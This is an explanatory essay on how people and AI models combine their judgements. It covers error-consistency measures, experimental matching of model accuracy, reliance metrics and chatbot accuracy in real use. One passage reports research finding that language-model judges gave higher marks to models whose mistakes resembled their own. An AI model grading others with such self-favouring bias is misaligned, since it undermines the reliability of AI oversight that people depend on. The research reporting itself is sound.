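But the last row shows why this conclusion is unsafe. The doctor makes 30 mistakes and model H only 10, so H must be right on at least 20 of the X-rays she gets wrong, and κ can't rise above 0.41. Of model H's 10 mistakes, 7 fall on X-rays that she also gets wrong, compared with 12 of model G's 20. In that sense, model H's mistakes are more like hers. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) warn about this problem in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* and conclude that κ is easy to interpret only when the two accuracies are similar. A model that makes no mistakes always has a κ of 0 with a person who makes some.

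If the person and the model are equally accurate, κ is the share of cases on which the model would have to copy the person's success or failure to produce the observed overlap, with independent results on the rest. Klein and colleagues prove that this interpretation also holds when the model's accuracy differs, as long as the person is right on exactly half of the cases. The expected match is then 50% for every model. They therefore recommend comparing models of different accuracy on cases that people get right about half the time. A very accurate model will still have a low κ, but only because it has few mistakes to share.

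Estimates of κ are also imprecise. Klein and colleagues resampled the cases many times, recalculated κ each time and took the middle 95% of the results. Even with 400 cases, this interval was about 0.2 wide, more than twice the difference between models G and H. When they applied the method to published comparisons of vision models, the general difference between people and machines held up, but many reported differences between models were not significant. An experimenter who chooses two models because one seems to overlap less with people should therefore check the difference on enough cases first.

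Comparing a model with each person separately seems to give nearly the same result as comparing it with the average person on each case. *More Accurate, Less Human* did both for 45 vision models, and the results never differed by more than 0.013. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) still uses error consistency as one of three measures of how similar mistakes are.

Error consistency has another limitation when there are more than two possible answers, because it counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even if a doctor wrongly diagnoses asthma and a model wrongly diagnoses heart failure. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor, CAPA, that counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

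Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 50 questions and both are wrong on 30, but they choose the same wrong answer on only 10 of the 30. Error consistency counts a match whenever both models are right or both are wrong, so the observed match is 80%. The expected match is 52%, which gives a κ of 0.58. CAPA instead uses the share of questions on which the models give the same answer, which is 60%. The expected share is 0.6 × 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.4)/3, or about 41%, because two independent models that are both wrong will pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time. CAPA is therefore 0.32, so the models are much less alike by this measure than by error consistency.

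CAPA can also use the probabilities that models assign to each option. If one model gives "yes" a 51% chance and another gives it 49%, their answers differ but their judgements are nearly identical. CAPA accounts for this by calculating how often the two would agree if each chose its answers at random according to its probabilities. People rarely give a probability for every option, so comparisons with people will usually have to rely on final answers alone. For yes-or-no questions, CAPA then gives the same result as error consistency.

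Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. If this is still true, it will get harder to find two leading models that are equally accurate but fail on different questions.

They also showed how to use such a measure when accuracies differ. They had nine language models mark the answers of other models, and used regression to separate the effect of similarity from that of accuracy. At a given level of accuracy, all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own. A researcher could do the same for human decisions by giving people advice from many models and estimating how team accuracy depends on each model's accuracy and on how much its errors overlap with people's. But models with unusual mistakes may also have different confidence scores or explanations, and the regression can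 adjust only for differences the researcher has measured.

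## What else can differ when accuracy matches?

Suppose two equally accurate models answer yes-or-no questions but don't always agree. Wherever they disagree, one of them is wrong, and because their scores are equal, each must be wrong on half of these cases. Nobody can compare two such models without also comparing two error distributions. (With more than two possible answers, the models could instead give different wrong answers to the same questions.)

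An experimenter who wants to study error distribution can vary it on purpose, which makes it the treatment. In a study of anything else, a difference in error distribution is a confound, a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. Suppose a hospital compares a model that highlights suspicious areas of the lung with an equally accurate model that doesn't. If the first model's mistakes happen to fall on easy X-rays, doctors will catch more of them, and the hospital will attribute the improvement to the highlights.

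### From equal scores to identical answers

An experimenter can reduce this confound by matching accuracy more strictly. Suppose again that a doctor diagnoses 70 of 100 X-rays correctly and two models each diagnose 80 correctly. If only the models' overall accuracy matches, one might mostly raise false alarms while the other mostly misses pneumonia. The doctor's best possible joint score with either model could also be anywhere from 80 to 100, as it was with models A and B.

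Matching accuracy within each class means that both models detect the same share of pneumonia and clear the same share of healthy lungs. Used alone, they then do equal harm, no matter how harmful each kind of mistake is. But how much their errors overlap with the doctor's can vary as much as before. If 50 of 100 X-rays show pneumonia, and in each class the doctor gets 35 right and each model gets 40, the best joint score still ranges from 80 to 100.

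A stricter comparison matches the two models' accuracy within each level of difficulty, measured by the share of people who get a case wrong. The models' errors then overlap with people's errors equally often on average. If 30% of doctors misread each X-ray at some level, then 30% of doctors share any mistake a model makes at that level. One model could still suit a particular doctor better. For instance, she might be unusually bad at spotting pneumonia behind the heart, and only one model might be good at it.

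The experimenter can rule that out by matching the models' accuracy on the cases each participant gets wrong. This takes more work, because the experimenter must first collect each participant's own answers and then choose cases, or write an artificial adviser's answers, to fit them. Even then, the models can differ in value. Model E was often wrong on portable X-rays, while model F's mistakes followed no pattern. If a participant's mistakes are unrelated to the model's within each kind of X-ray, both models are right on 24 of the 30 X-rays she gets wrong. Yet she can score 88 with model E once she knows its weakness, and only 80 with model F.

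The strictest way to match models is to require the same answer from each in every case. They can then differ only in things like confidence scores, explanations or what people know about the model. These differences can still matter. For example, inflated confidence scores raised British participants' accuracy by about five points.

Each stricter match rules out more rival explanations, but it also removes more of the differences that could make one model more useful. An experimenter who matched human-like and reverse aids within each level of difficulty would have nothing left to compare, because difficulty alone determined where their mistakes fell. It makes sense to stop just before the match that would remove the property under test:

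| Property under test | Strictest match in this sequence that leaves it free to vary |
|---|---|
| Balance of false alarms and misses | Overall accuracy |
| Average error overlap with people | Within each class |
| How easily people can learn where a model fails | On the cases the person gets wrong |
| Confidence scores or explanations | Every answer |

Experimenters can also match accuracy within any group of cases that participants might notice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an AI combined two assessments, one based on an image and one based on a list of attributes. Its advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust the advice more. But when they agreed, showing people both assessments raised the share of correct advice they followed from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When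 the assessments disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. People apparently took agreement as confirmation. If the AI had been more accurate when its assessments agreed, as one would normally expect, the researchers couldn't have told this mistake from good judgement.

### Different rates of disagreement

Two equally accurate models can contradict people at very different rates, and this makes it hard to compare how much influence they have. The human-like and reverse aids tested by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues are a good example:

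| Measure | Human-like aids | Reverse aids |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the aid before advice | 74% | 43% |
| Agreement with the aid after advice | 84% | 58% |
| Increase in agreement | 10 points | 14 points |
| Opposing advice accepted | 43% | 26% |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the second measure the agreement fraction and the last one the switch fraction. The agreement fraction is misleading here because people who ignored the advice would have agreed with the human-like aids 74% of the time.

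The switch fraction counts only opposing advice, but this doesn't make the comparison fair, because opposing advice comes up on different cases in each group. When nearly everyone judges a photograph correctly, the human-like aid is right too, so it contradicts only the few people who got it wrong. The reverse aid is wrong, so it contradicts the many who got it right and have good reason to keep their answer. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable across all 50 cases, but not across the cases where an aid contradicted someone.

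Grgić-Hlača and colleagues partly corrected for this with a regression that included random effects for questions and people, which allowed some questions to make everyone more willing to switch and some people to switch more than others. The gap between the two kinds of aid stayed at about 17 percentage points. This correction works if one aid contradicts people more often on questions where everybody is reluctant to switch. It can't fully work when two aids give opposite answers to the same question, because they then contradict different people. On the easy photograph, one aid contradicts those who were wrong and the other contradicts those who were right, so a single adjustment for that photograph can't account for both.

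A cleaner comparison would use only the questions to which both aids give the same answer. In the age task, each of the 76% accurate aids was wrong about 12 of the 50 photographs, and the human-like and reverse aids were never wrong about the same ones, so both were right about the other 26. On those, both aids contradict only people who were wrong, so any remaining difference in acceptance must come from what people have come to think of each aid. But this comparison leaves out every mistake the aids made. In the task about defendants, where the less accurate aids were right only 60% of the time, it would also leave just 10 of the 50 cases.

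For the value of assistance, the simplest remedy is to count every case, whether or not the aid contradicted anyone. Opposing advice can then help explain the result. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to do this that judges each group by the best it could have done on its own cases. They compare a person's score with two others:

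1. The score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same cases and the same two answers, and always follows whichever party is more likely to be right.
2. The score of an ideal decision-maker who has to accept the same share of opposing advice as the person did, but chooses the best advice to accept.

The gap between these two scores is the reliance loss, the cost of accepting too much or too little advice. The gap between the second score and the person's own is the discrimination loss, the cost of accepting the wrong advice. (This is the person's discrimination, not that of the model's confidence scores.)

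Suppose the doctor accepts half of all opposing advice, whatever the X-ray. Models E and F each contradict her on 38 X-rays and are right on 24 of them, so she scores 75 with either. The framework shows that she has a different problem with each model:

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal score | 88 | 80 |
| Ideal score when accepting half of opposing advice | 87.6 | 75 |
| Her score | 75 | 75 |
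| Reliance loss | 0.4 | 5 |
| Discrimination loss | 12.6 | 0 |

With model F, she should simply accept more advice. With model E, she already accepts about the right amount, but she should accept it on ordinary X-rays and reject it on portable ones. (Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that an ideal decision-maker could gain over the better party alone, which is zero for model F, so the table gives them in X-rays.)

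The calculation requires the person's own answer to each case. Where an experiment didn't record one, Berger and colleagues estimated acceptance by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group who didn't. For each case, they took the share of the control group who disagreed with the model and calculated what fraction of that disagreement the advice had removed. They then averaged over cases, giving each case equal weight however many people disagreed with the model. The estimates are rough, partly because they set the acceptance rate to zero wherever the data gave an impossible value.

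### Reputation and timing

What people are told about a model's accuracy can affect how they use it, even if nothing else differs. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) reports an experiment in which people tried to detect lies with advice from an AI of low, medium or high quality. People who weren't told the AI's quality switched to its answer equally often at all three levels. When the researchers disclosed the quality, people switched less often to the low- and medium-quality AIs' answers, but about as often to the high-quality AI's answers.

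An experimenter who labels one model "80% accurate" and doesn't label the other has therefore changed both the model and what people are told about it. Giving every group the same true figure, or none, avoids this problem. The choice between the two depends on the experiment's purpose. People thought the human-like aids were more accurate than the reverse aids, and stating the real figure might have reduced that difference and its effects. If a hospital would tell its doctors a model's accuracy, experimenters should tell their participants too. The effect of stating a figure may fade, though. Papenmeier and colleagues cite work by Yin and colleagues in which a high stated accuracy increased trust, but less so once people saw the system perform worse than stated.

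The order of a model's mistakes also matters. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, asked 116 people to review a simulated classifier's labels for 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods. Everyone saw the same labels, 19 of them correct, but some people saw all the correct ones first and others saw all the wrong ones first. Among people with at least a year of university courses in entomology, those who saw the mistakes first trusted the system significantly less over the session. The order made no such difference to novices, who couldn't recognise many of the mistakes.

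Nourani and colleagues measured trust, but the timing of errors can affect behaviour too. *When Algorithms Err* describes two experiments in which the effect of a large error on people's reliance depended on whether it came early or late, and on how they used the algorithm. It isn't clear whether early or late errors are generally worse. Freel et al. (2025) point to evidence that people give recent events more weight than earlier ones, which would make late errors more damaging.

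Shuffling the cases for each participant averages these effects out. The experimenter can also put both models' mistakes in the same positions, such as cases 3, 8, 14 and 19. Experiments on difficulty need particular care. Anthis and colleagues wanted participants to notice whether an AI tool failed on simple or complex diagrams, so they showed the diagrams roughly in order of complexity. If every sequence had started with the simplest diagrams, mistakes on simple diagrams would always have come first, so they randomly chose for each participant whether to start with the simplest or the most complex.

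### The people in each group and the measure of success

Random assignment makes two groups equally skilled only on average. If people's solo accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the averages of two groups of 50 will typically differ by about two points. That is not much less than the estimated three-point difference between human-like and reverse aids. Recording everyone's answers before they receive advice lets an experimenter check for such a difference and compare each person's gain instead of their final score. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found no significant difference in these initial answers (p = .80).

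People also differ in ways that a solo test can't measure. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the experiments by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, separating each person's judgement from their deference. They defined deference as how much better a person did when the AI was right than when it was wrong. On book reviews, people varied about half as much in deference as in judgement. On beer reviews and questions from a law school admission test (the LSAT), they varied nearly as much in deference as in judgement. A group that happens to contain more deferential people will do better with a model that is usually right, regardless of the model's other qualities. In conversations with chatbots, people's ability to work with the AI was only moderately correlated with their ability to answer questions alone (0.34).

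One remedy is to have everyone start with the same practice model, which gives a baseline for how much they defer. Another is to have each person use both models in random order. This keeps differences between people from skewing the comparison, but habits learned with the first model may carry over to the second.

Measuring the wrong outcome can also mislead experimenters, most often when they ask people how useful a model was. On a five-point scale, people rated human-like aids 0.4 points more useful than reverse aids, even though the reverse aids improved their decisions slightly more. They rated the 84% accurate aids about 0.7 points more useful than the others, which were 67% accurate on average, so reversed mistakes lowered an aid's rating about as much as losing ten percentage points of accuracy would. Ratings may help predict whether people will adopt a tool, but measuring its value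 requires checking people's decisions against known answers.

A team's overall accuracy can also improve while it misses more of the cases it is looking for. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied medical novices who looked for lung cancer in CT scans. Those who had AI help only while diagnosing were 75% accurate, compared with 68% for those without any help, because they raised fewer false alarms. But the share of cancers they caught was nine percentage points lower. Novices who also had AI help during training were 81% accurate and caught more cancers than those without any help.

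A hospital that relies on second opinions should also check whether its doctors make the same mistakes. He and colleagues simulated committees in which a third novice broke ties between two others. Without AI, these committees fell well short of the accuracy they would have had if their members' mistakes had been independent. With AI help during diagnosis, the shortfall was about a third as large. Two models that lead to equally accurate individual decisions could differ in this respect, and an experiment that scores each person separately would not show this difference.

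### Would the result hold for other questions?

Every experiment uses a limited set of questions, and its result may depend on which ones the researchers chose. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found complementarity on all three of their tasks, but the same might not be true of other, similar questions. Riedl and Weidmann's reanalysis shows how much the choice of questions can matter.

To find out, Riedl and Weidmann fitted a statistical model that estimated how hard each question was with and without AI help. They then repeatedly reweighted the questions at random, as if the researchers had drawn a different sample, while keeping the AI's accuracy the same. The table shows how far people with the AI beat the better of the two parties alone:

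| Task | Questions | AI wrong on | Team's lead over the better party | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 50 | 8 | 3.6 points | 1.0 to 6.6 |
| Beer reviews | 50 | 8 | 4.8 points | 1.0 to 7.2 |
| LSAT questions | 20 | 7 | 4.2 points | −2.1 to 9.9 |

Complementarity generalised to new questions on the two tasks where people judged whether a review was positive. On the LSAT task, the human-AI team's lead was about as large, but with only 20 questions it could easily have come from the choice of questions. On questions the AI got wrong, people with its advice scored 11 to 14 points lower than people without it, and this result generalised to new questions on all three tasks.

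Comparisons between equally accurate models are at least as vulnerable to the choice of cases. If a model is right on 16 of 20 cases, the experiment shows how people respond to the model's mistakes on only four cases. Suppose the true advantage of one model over another varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The choice of cases alone then gives the estimated advantage a standard error of more than three points with 20 cases, and 1.5 points with 100. Giving each participant a different sample of cases helps here too, and including random effects for cases makes the margin of error reflect which cases were chosen.

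### When users write the questions

Matching accuracy is harder with chatbots because the model answers whatever the user types. A benchmark gives the model the full question and all the options, but a user may leave out details, describe the problem badly or ask about only part of it. Accuracy on the benchmark then differs from accuracy in use, which is how often the model gives the right answer in real conversations.

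For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected the conversations with GPT-4o and Llama that Riedl and Weidmann later analysed, and tested both models alone on the same 396 benchmark questions. The models' accuracy alone differed from that of their users by an average of 21 percentage points when the models had to reply with a single letter, and by 10 when they could answer freely. Two models that are equally accurate in one test format may therefore not be in another, let alone when people use them.

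GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama when both could answer freely. Their users' accuracy differed by only nine points when people went straight to the chatbot, and by five when they had to try the question alone first. A model's accuracy on each question was also a poor guide to its users' accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would have been around 0.9 if users had matched the model's accuracy on each question. Users lost some right answers by asking unclear questions, but they also caught some of the models' mistakes, especially those of Llama, which made more.

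The gap can be much larger when people have to describe a problem in their own words. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of everyday medical situations. Participants had to say what care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some could chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would, and mostly used search engines and the National Health Service website.

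| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a relevant condition when given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants using any of the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. Participants using a model chose the right care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

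Information was lost partly because people often didn't tell the model enough. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message contained only some of the relevant details, and the user added more later in only seven of those. People also failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions people finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, which is hardly better. Small differences in wording could matter too. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

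The table also shows why matching models on a benchmark doesn't reliably match their accuracy in conversation. Command R+ was the least accurate model when given the full description, yet it mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. The differences in the second row are small enough to be chance, but nothing suggests that the ranking in the first row holds in conversation. Scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions also didn't predict how well people did with the models.

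All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will help real users. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on judging how urgently a patient needs care. It found that some of their apparent failures came from the exam-style format and the way the test posed the question. A benchmark can therefore understate or overstate a model's accuracy in use.

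*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical benchmarks skip the stage at which someone turns a patient's complaint into a clear case. Doctors do this by taking a history, which contributes much to the diagnosis. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after the referral letter and history matched the final one in 66 cases. Two models with equal medical knowledge could therefore differ in value if only one asks the right questions.

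Simulated users would make it cheaper to measure accuracy in use, but Bean and colleagues found that they behaved too differently from real users. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and it did well on different scenarios than people did. Chang and colleagues had more success after training a simulated user on real conversations, which improved its correlation with real users' accuracy by more than 20 points.

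An experimenter could instead try both chatbots with a small group of people and match the chatbots on how often they answer correctly in conversation. But a chatbot may do well on this measure because it is good at drawing information out of people, and matching would remove that advantage from the comparison. Someone choosing between two chatbots with the same benchmark score would want to include that advantage, so they should let people talk to the chatbots freely and compare the decisions people make. Matching on accuracy in conversation makes more sense for a researcher who wants to isolate something else, such as how the chatbots express doubt.

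### What artificial advisers leave out

Artificial advisers give an experimenter the most control over mistakes, but trained models may not make the same mistakes. In the chatbot data, for example, the models tended to do worse on questions that were harder for people, unlike the reverse aids, which did better on them. Riedl and Weidmann found that the correlation between a question's difficulty for people and the model's success on it was −0.40 for GPT-4o and −0.58 for Llama.

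A trained model's mistakes can also come with warning signs. A model that misreads an easy X-ray might report low confidence or highlight an irrelevant part of the image, and either could help a doctor catch the mistake. In the arthropod experiment, an entomologist marked the parts of each photograph that she would have used to identify the animal, and the system presented these as its explanation even when its label was wrong. Few real classifiers would produce such good explanations for wrong labels, and few people would use a classifier that was right only 47.5% of the time.

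Grgić-Hlača and colleagues acknowledge that real decision aids may differ less than theirs did. They suggest that developers with several equally accurate models could choose between them by how similar their mistakes are to people's. Their human-like and reverse aids contradicted people at rates 31 percentage points apart, and the estimated difference in final accuracy was three percentage points. For Sonnet and Gemini, the share of questions that only the person or only the model answered correctly differed by just one percentage point. If the effect on accuracy shrinks in proportion, choosing between two such models this way would change people's accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point. Testing that assumption would require an experiment with trained models that are equally accurate and differ much more than these two.

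## How much accuracy is a better-suited model worth?

Few buyers choose between models with exactly the same accuracy. The doctor is more likely to have to choose between an 80%-accurate model that makes up for her weaknesses and a slightly more accurate one that mostly repeats her judgement. How much accuracy she should give up for the better-suited model depends on what an extra point of accuracy is worth to her and how much of that model's advantage she would use.

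### The case for accuracy

Better models usually help people more. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g) to compare results across tasks. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

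People with AI help outperformed people without it by 0.74 in experiments where the AI was better at the task, and by about 0.46 where people were better. These figures compare different experiments, so they don't prove that raising a model's accuracy causes the larger gain. People who are already good at a task also have less room to improve.

Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. The quality of confidence scores may still matter, because the average mixes informative scores with uninformative ones. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same studies, suggests that explanations help mainly when people get feedback. Still, this evidence gives buyers little reason to assume that a model with explanations would be more useful.

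A newer meta-analysis of generative AI found much the same. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found the studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI help again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI again helped more where it outperformed people. This time explanations were associated with larger gains, but Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for multiple comparisons. Small experiments tended to report larger gains, so the average may be too high.

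A model's own accuracy is also easy to measure. A hospital can run a model on thousands of stored X-rays overnight, but it has to recruit doctors to measure team accuracy. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an experiment needs about 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in team accuracy. Using each person's unaided score as a baseline would reduce that number, but few hospitals could run such a trial for every model they consider.

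A diagnostic model's accuracy on a given set of X-rays is the same whoever consults it, but how much its errors overlap with a doctor's also depends on the doctor. A hospital that buys one model for 50 doctors can't suit all of them, and a model that compensates for a doctor's weakness loses that advantage if she overcomes the weakness or leaves.

Extra accuracy is also a safer bet. If a person's habits stay the same, a model that corrects one of its mistakes can only raise her expected score. Lower error overlap at the same accuracy raises her score only if she accepts correct opposing advice more readily than wrong opposing advice. (A more accurate update can still do harm if it changes where the model fails and she keeps her old habits.)

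### What new evidence is worth

The shared-evidence theory shows how much model accuracy new information is worth. Suppose a model has all the doctor's evidence and some of its own. Her opinion then adds nothing, so she should follow the model, and team accuracy equals the model's accuracy. If a second model has only evidence that is new to her, its capability adds to hers, and together they reach an accuracy of Φ(√((τ₁ + τ₂)/2)), where τ₁ and τ₂ are their capabilities. The two models are equally useful to her when these team accuracies match.

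For a doctor who is right 75% of the time and combines evidence ideally, the exchange rates are:

| Model whose evidence is all new to her | Equally useful model that already has all her evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 65% accurate | 78% accurate | 13 points |
| 75% | 83% | 8 points |
| 85% | 89% | 4 points |
| 95% | 96.2% | 1.2 points |
| 98% | 98.5% | 0.5 points |

New evidence can therefore make up for a large gap in accuracy when models are mediocre, but only a small one when they are very good. It also helps less when only part of the model's evidence is new. For example, a 75%-accurate model that shares half its evidence with the decision-maker is as useful to her as a 78%-accurate model that has all of her evidence.

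*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) found that a better-suited partner was worth even more accuracy in image classification. In the study, 145 people and five classifiers sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, and a statistical formula combined their answers in pairs. The underlying judgements of a person and a classifier had a correlation of about 0.33, compared with 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two classifiers.

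Their equations imply that an 80%-accurate person gains as much from a typical classifier with 63% accuracy as from a second person with 80% accuracy, because the classifier's judgements are less closely correlated with hers. The lower correlation makes up for a difference of 17 percentage points in accuracy. However, a person paired with AlexNet, one of the weaker classifiers, did not always do better than two people.

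The formula also had advantages that a person taking advice lacks. It learned from examples how reliable each party was and how closely their judgements were related, and it used both parties' confidence. On the most distorted pictures, a version that used confidence was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 63.6% for an otherwise identical version without it. The 17-point figure is therefore a better estimate of what a good combination rule could gain than of what a doctor would gain from reading a model's answer.

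### What people would actually gain

People who take advice capture much less of this benefit. In Berger and colleagues' data, people accepted 34% of correct opposing advice and 20% of wrong opposing advice. At those rates, an extra point of model accuracy raises team accuracy by 0.20 to 0.34 points. Reducing error overlap by one point at the same model accuracy raises team accuracy by only 0.14 points, about as much as half a point of model accuracy would.

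The doctor's two hypothetical models are both 80% accurate and differ in overlap as much as possible. At these rates, model B, which is never wrong when she is, still leads model A by only about three points. Model A would have to correct about eight of its 20 mistakes to catch up, which would make it 88% accurate. Leading general-purpose models may differ in overlap by only a point or so, in which case a one-point lead in accuracy would usually matter more.

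The experiments with artificial advisers also suggest that a better-suited model can be worth several points of accuracy. By the earlier estimate, reverse aids improved people's accuracy by three points more than equally accurate human-like aids did. Given how often people accepted the human-like aids' advice, those aids would have needed to be six to nine points more accurate to help as much. In Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots, highly informative confidence scores more than made up for an 11-point deficit in accuracy. Both experiments used differences between advisers that developers may be unable to reproduce.

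ChatBench, the collection of 7,336 conversations between people and two chatbots, gives a more realistic estimate. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4o alone was 25 points more accurate than Llama alone, but people using GPT-4o were only five to nine points more accurate than people using Llama. Each point of model accuracy was therefore worth roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points to a user, close to the estimate from Berger and colleagues' data.

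Kong and colleagues used part of ChatBench to estimate how much weight people give to a model's evidence. They kept 2,199 cases in which a person answered a question alone, the chatbot recommended a definite answer, and the person answered again. This selection partly explains why both chatbots look more accurate here than in other analyses of ChatBench:

| | Chatbot alone | Person with chatbot |
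|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama | 78.7% | 79.5% |

People alone were right 61.2% of the time, and both chatbots improved on that a great deal. The gain was 8.1 percentage points larger with GPT-4o than with the other chatbot, and Kong and colleagues attribute about 93% of that difference to GPT-4o's greater capability. People behaved similarly with both chatbots. This is good evidence for the accuracy case, although the chatbots also differed in how much new evidence they offered.

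Kong and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI's evidence only 28.5% of the weight that an ideal user would. At that weight, the 75%-accurate doctor would reach about 80% with a 75%-accurate model whose evidence was all new to her, instead of the 83% she would reach with ideal weighting. With the 83%-accurate model that has all her evidence, she would reach only 79% if she counted the shared evidence twice. But if she realised that the model had all her evidence, she could follow it and be right 83% of the time. The exchange rate therefore depends on whether users know when to defer completely, which is hard for an observer to tell.

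GPT-4o's users would have done better to trust it more. When they disagreed with it, they followed its advice 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that followed its advice in 92% of these disagreements, which raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, a similar rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Both rules used only the person's confidence and the chatbot's usual accuracy on each question, whereas people could also read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong.

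The overlap estimates give little reason to choose one chatbot over the other. People already had about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's. If a person and a model are each right 75% of the time, the theory implies that this difference would change an ideal user's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Overlap varied more between subjects, from about 20% in mathematics to almost none in moral reasoning. These percentages come from a simplified theory applied to exam questions and could be quite different for doctors reading X-rays.

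### Training a model to be a better partner

Some researchers have tried to improve joint decisions by giving up some of the model's accuracy. In 2020, Bansal and colleagues argued that the most accurate AI is not always the best teammate and proposed a way to train a better one. They imagined a user who either accepts the model's answer or ignores it and solves the case herself. In their main example, she earns one point for a right decision and loses one for a wrong decision. When she solves a case herself, she always gets it right but loses half a point for doing so.

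She therefore earns half a point per case by working alone, and should accept the model's answer only when the model is at least 75% confident. Below that level, the model's accuracy doesn't matter to her because she ignores its answer. So a model could make more mistakes on those cases and still be more useful, as long as it gave her more correct answers with at least 75% confidence.

Bansal and colleagues tested this idea with simulated users on four real data sets. They first trained models for accuracy, then retrained them to maximise the user's expected score. The results for their simpler models were:

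| Prediction task | Change in model's accuracy | Change in expected score per case | Change in actual score per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (FICO) | −24.7 points | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| Credit risk (German data) | −1.5 points | 0 | −0.019 |
| Reoffending | −17.0 points | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 points | +0.066 | −0.035 |

The expected score depends on how confident the model is in the correct answer, so it rises when the model becomes more confident in a correct answer that the user would have accepted anyway. The actual score counts only whether the user's decisions were right and whether she had to solve the case herself. It fell on all four tasks, and did so again when the researchers used small neural networks.

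On the FICO data, the retrained model's predictions were uncertain for every case, so the user ignored them and earned the same half point she would have earned without the model. The method worked on an artificial data set designed to illustrate the idea, where the actual score rose by 0.061 even though the model's accuracy fell by 16.5 points. Giving up accuracy can therefore raise the actual score, but these experiments give little reason to expect this on ordinary data. When the researchers reduced the real data sets to two features and searched directly for models with higher actual scores, the largest gain on new cases was 0.007.

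Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, had more success with routing. Their system decides whether to classify a case itself or consult a person, which incurs a penalty. They trained the classifier together with the rule for when to consult, so cases that a person will probably handle have less influence on the classifier, and it can specialise in the rest.

The experiments covered two tasks: classifying galaxies and detecting breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. In both, the combined human-machine system outperformed people alone and the machine alone. Training the two parts together helped most when the classifier was too limited to master the whole task, or when one kind of mistake was worse than the other. With a more powerful classifier, training has less need to favor some cases over others. The experiments used recorded human answers, so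 nobody had to decide whether to trust the machine's answers.

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that when a model advises people, correcting them conflicts with keeping their trust. A model that specialises in cases people find hard may contradict them on cases where they feel sure, and they may then ignore its advice when they need it.

Their solution is an ensemble of two specialist models. One learns to match people's answers where people are confident, and the other learns to give correct answers where people are unsure. For each case, the system shows the answer of whichever specialist is more confident. Amin and colleagues tested it on pictures of everyday objects and dog breeds, with simulated users who were right 65.1% of the time alone:

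| Adviser | Adviser alone | User with adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained for accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Model trained for cases where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Model trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Ensemble of two specialists | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Training for team accuracy traded 4.9 points of the model's own accuracy for a 1.8-point gain in the team's. The ensemble raised team accuracy by six points, but it was also 12.8 points more accurate than the model trained for accuracy, so its success supports the case for accuracy at least as much as the case for a better-suited model. The researchers had also stopped training the individual models at about human accuracy to leave room for people to contribute, so a developer who wanted only the most accurate model could probably have done better than 69.9%.

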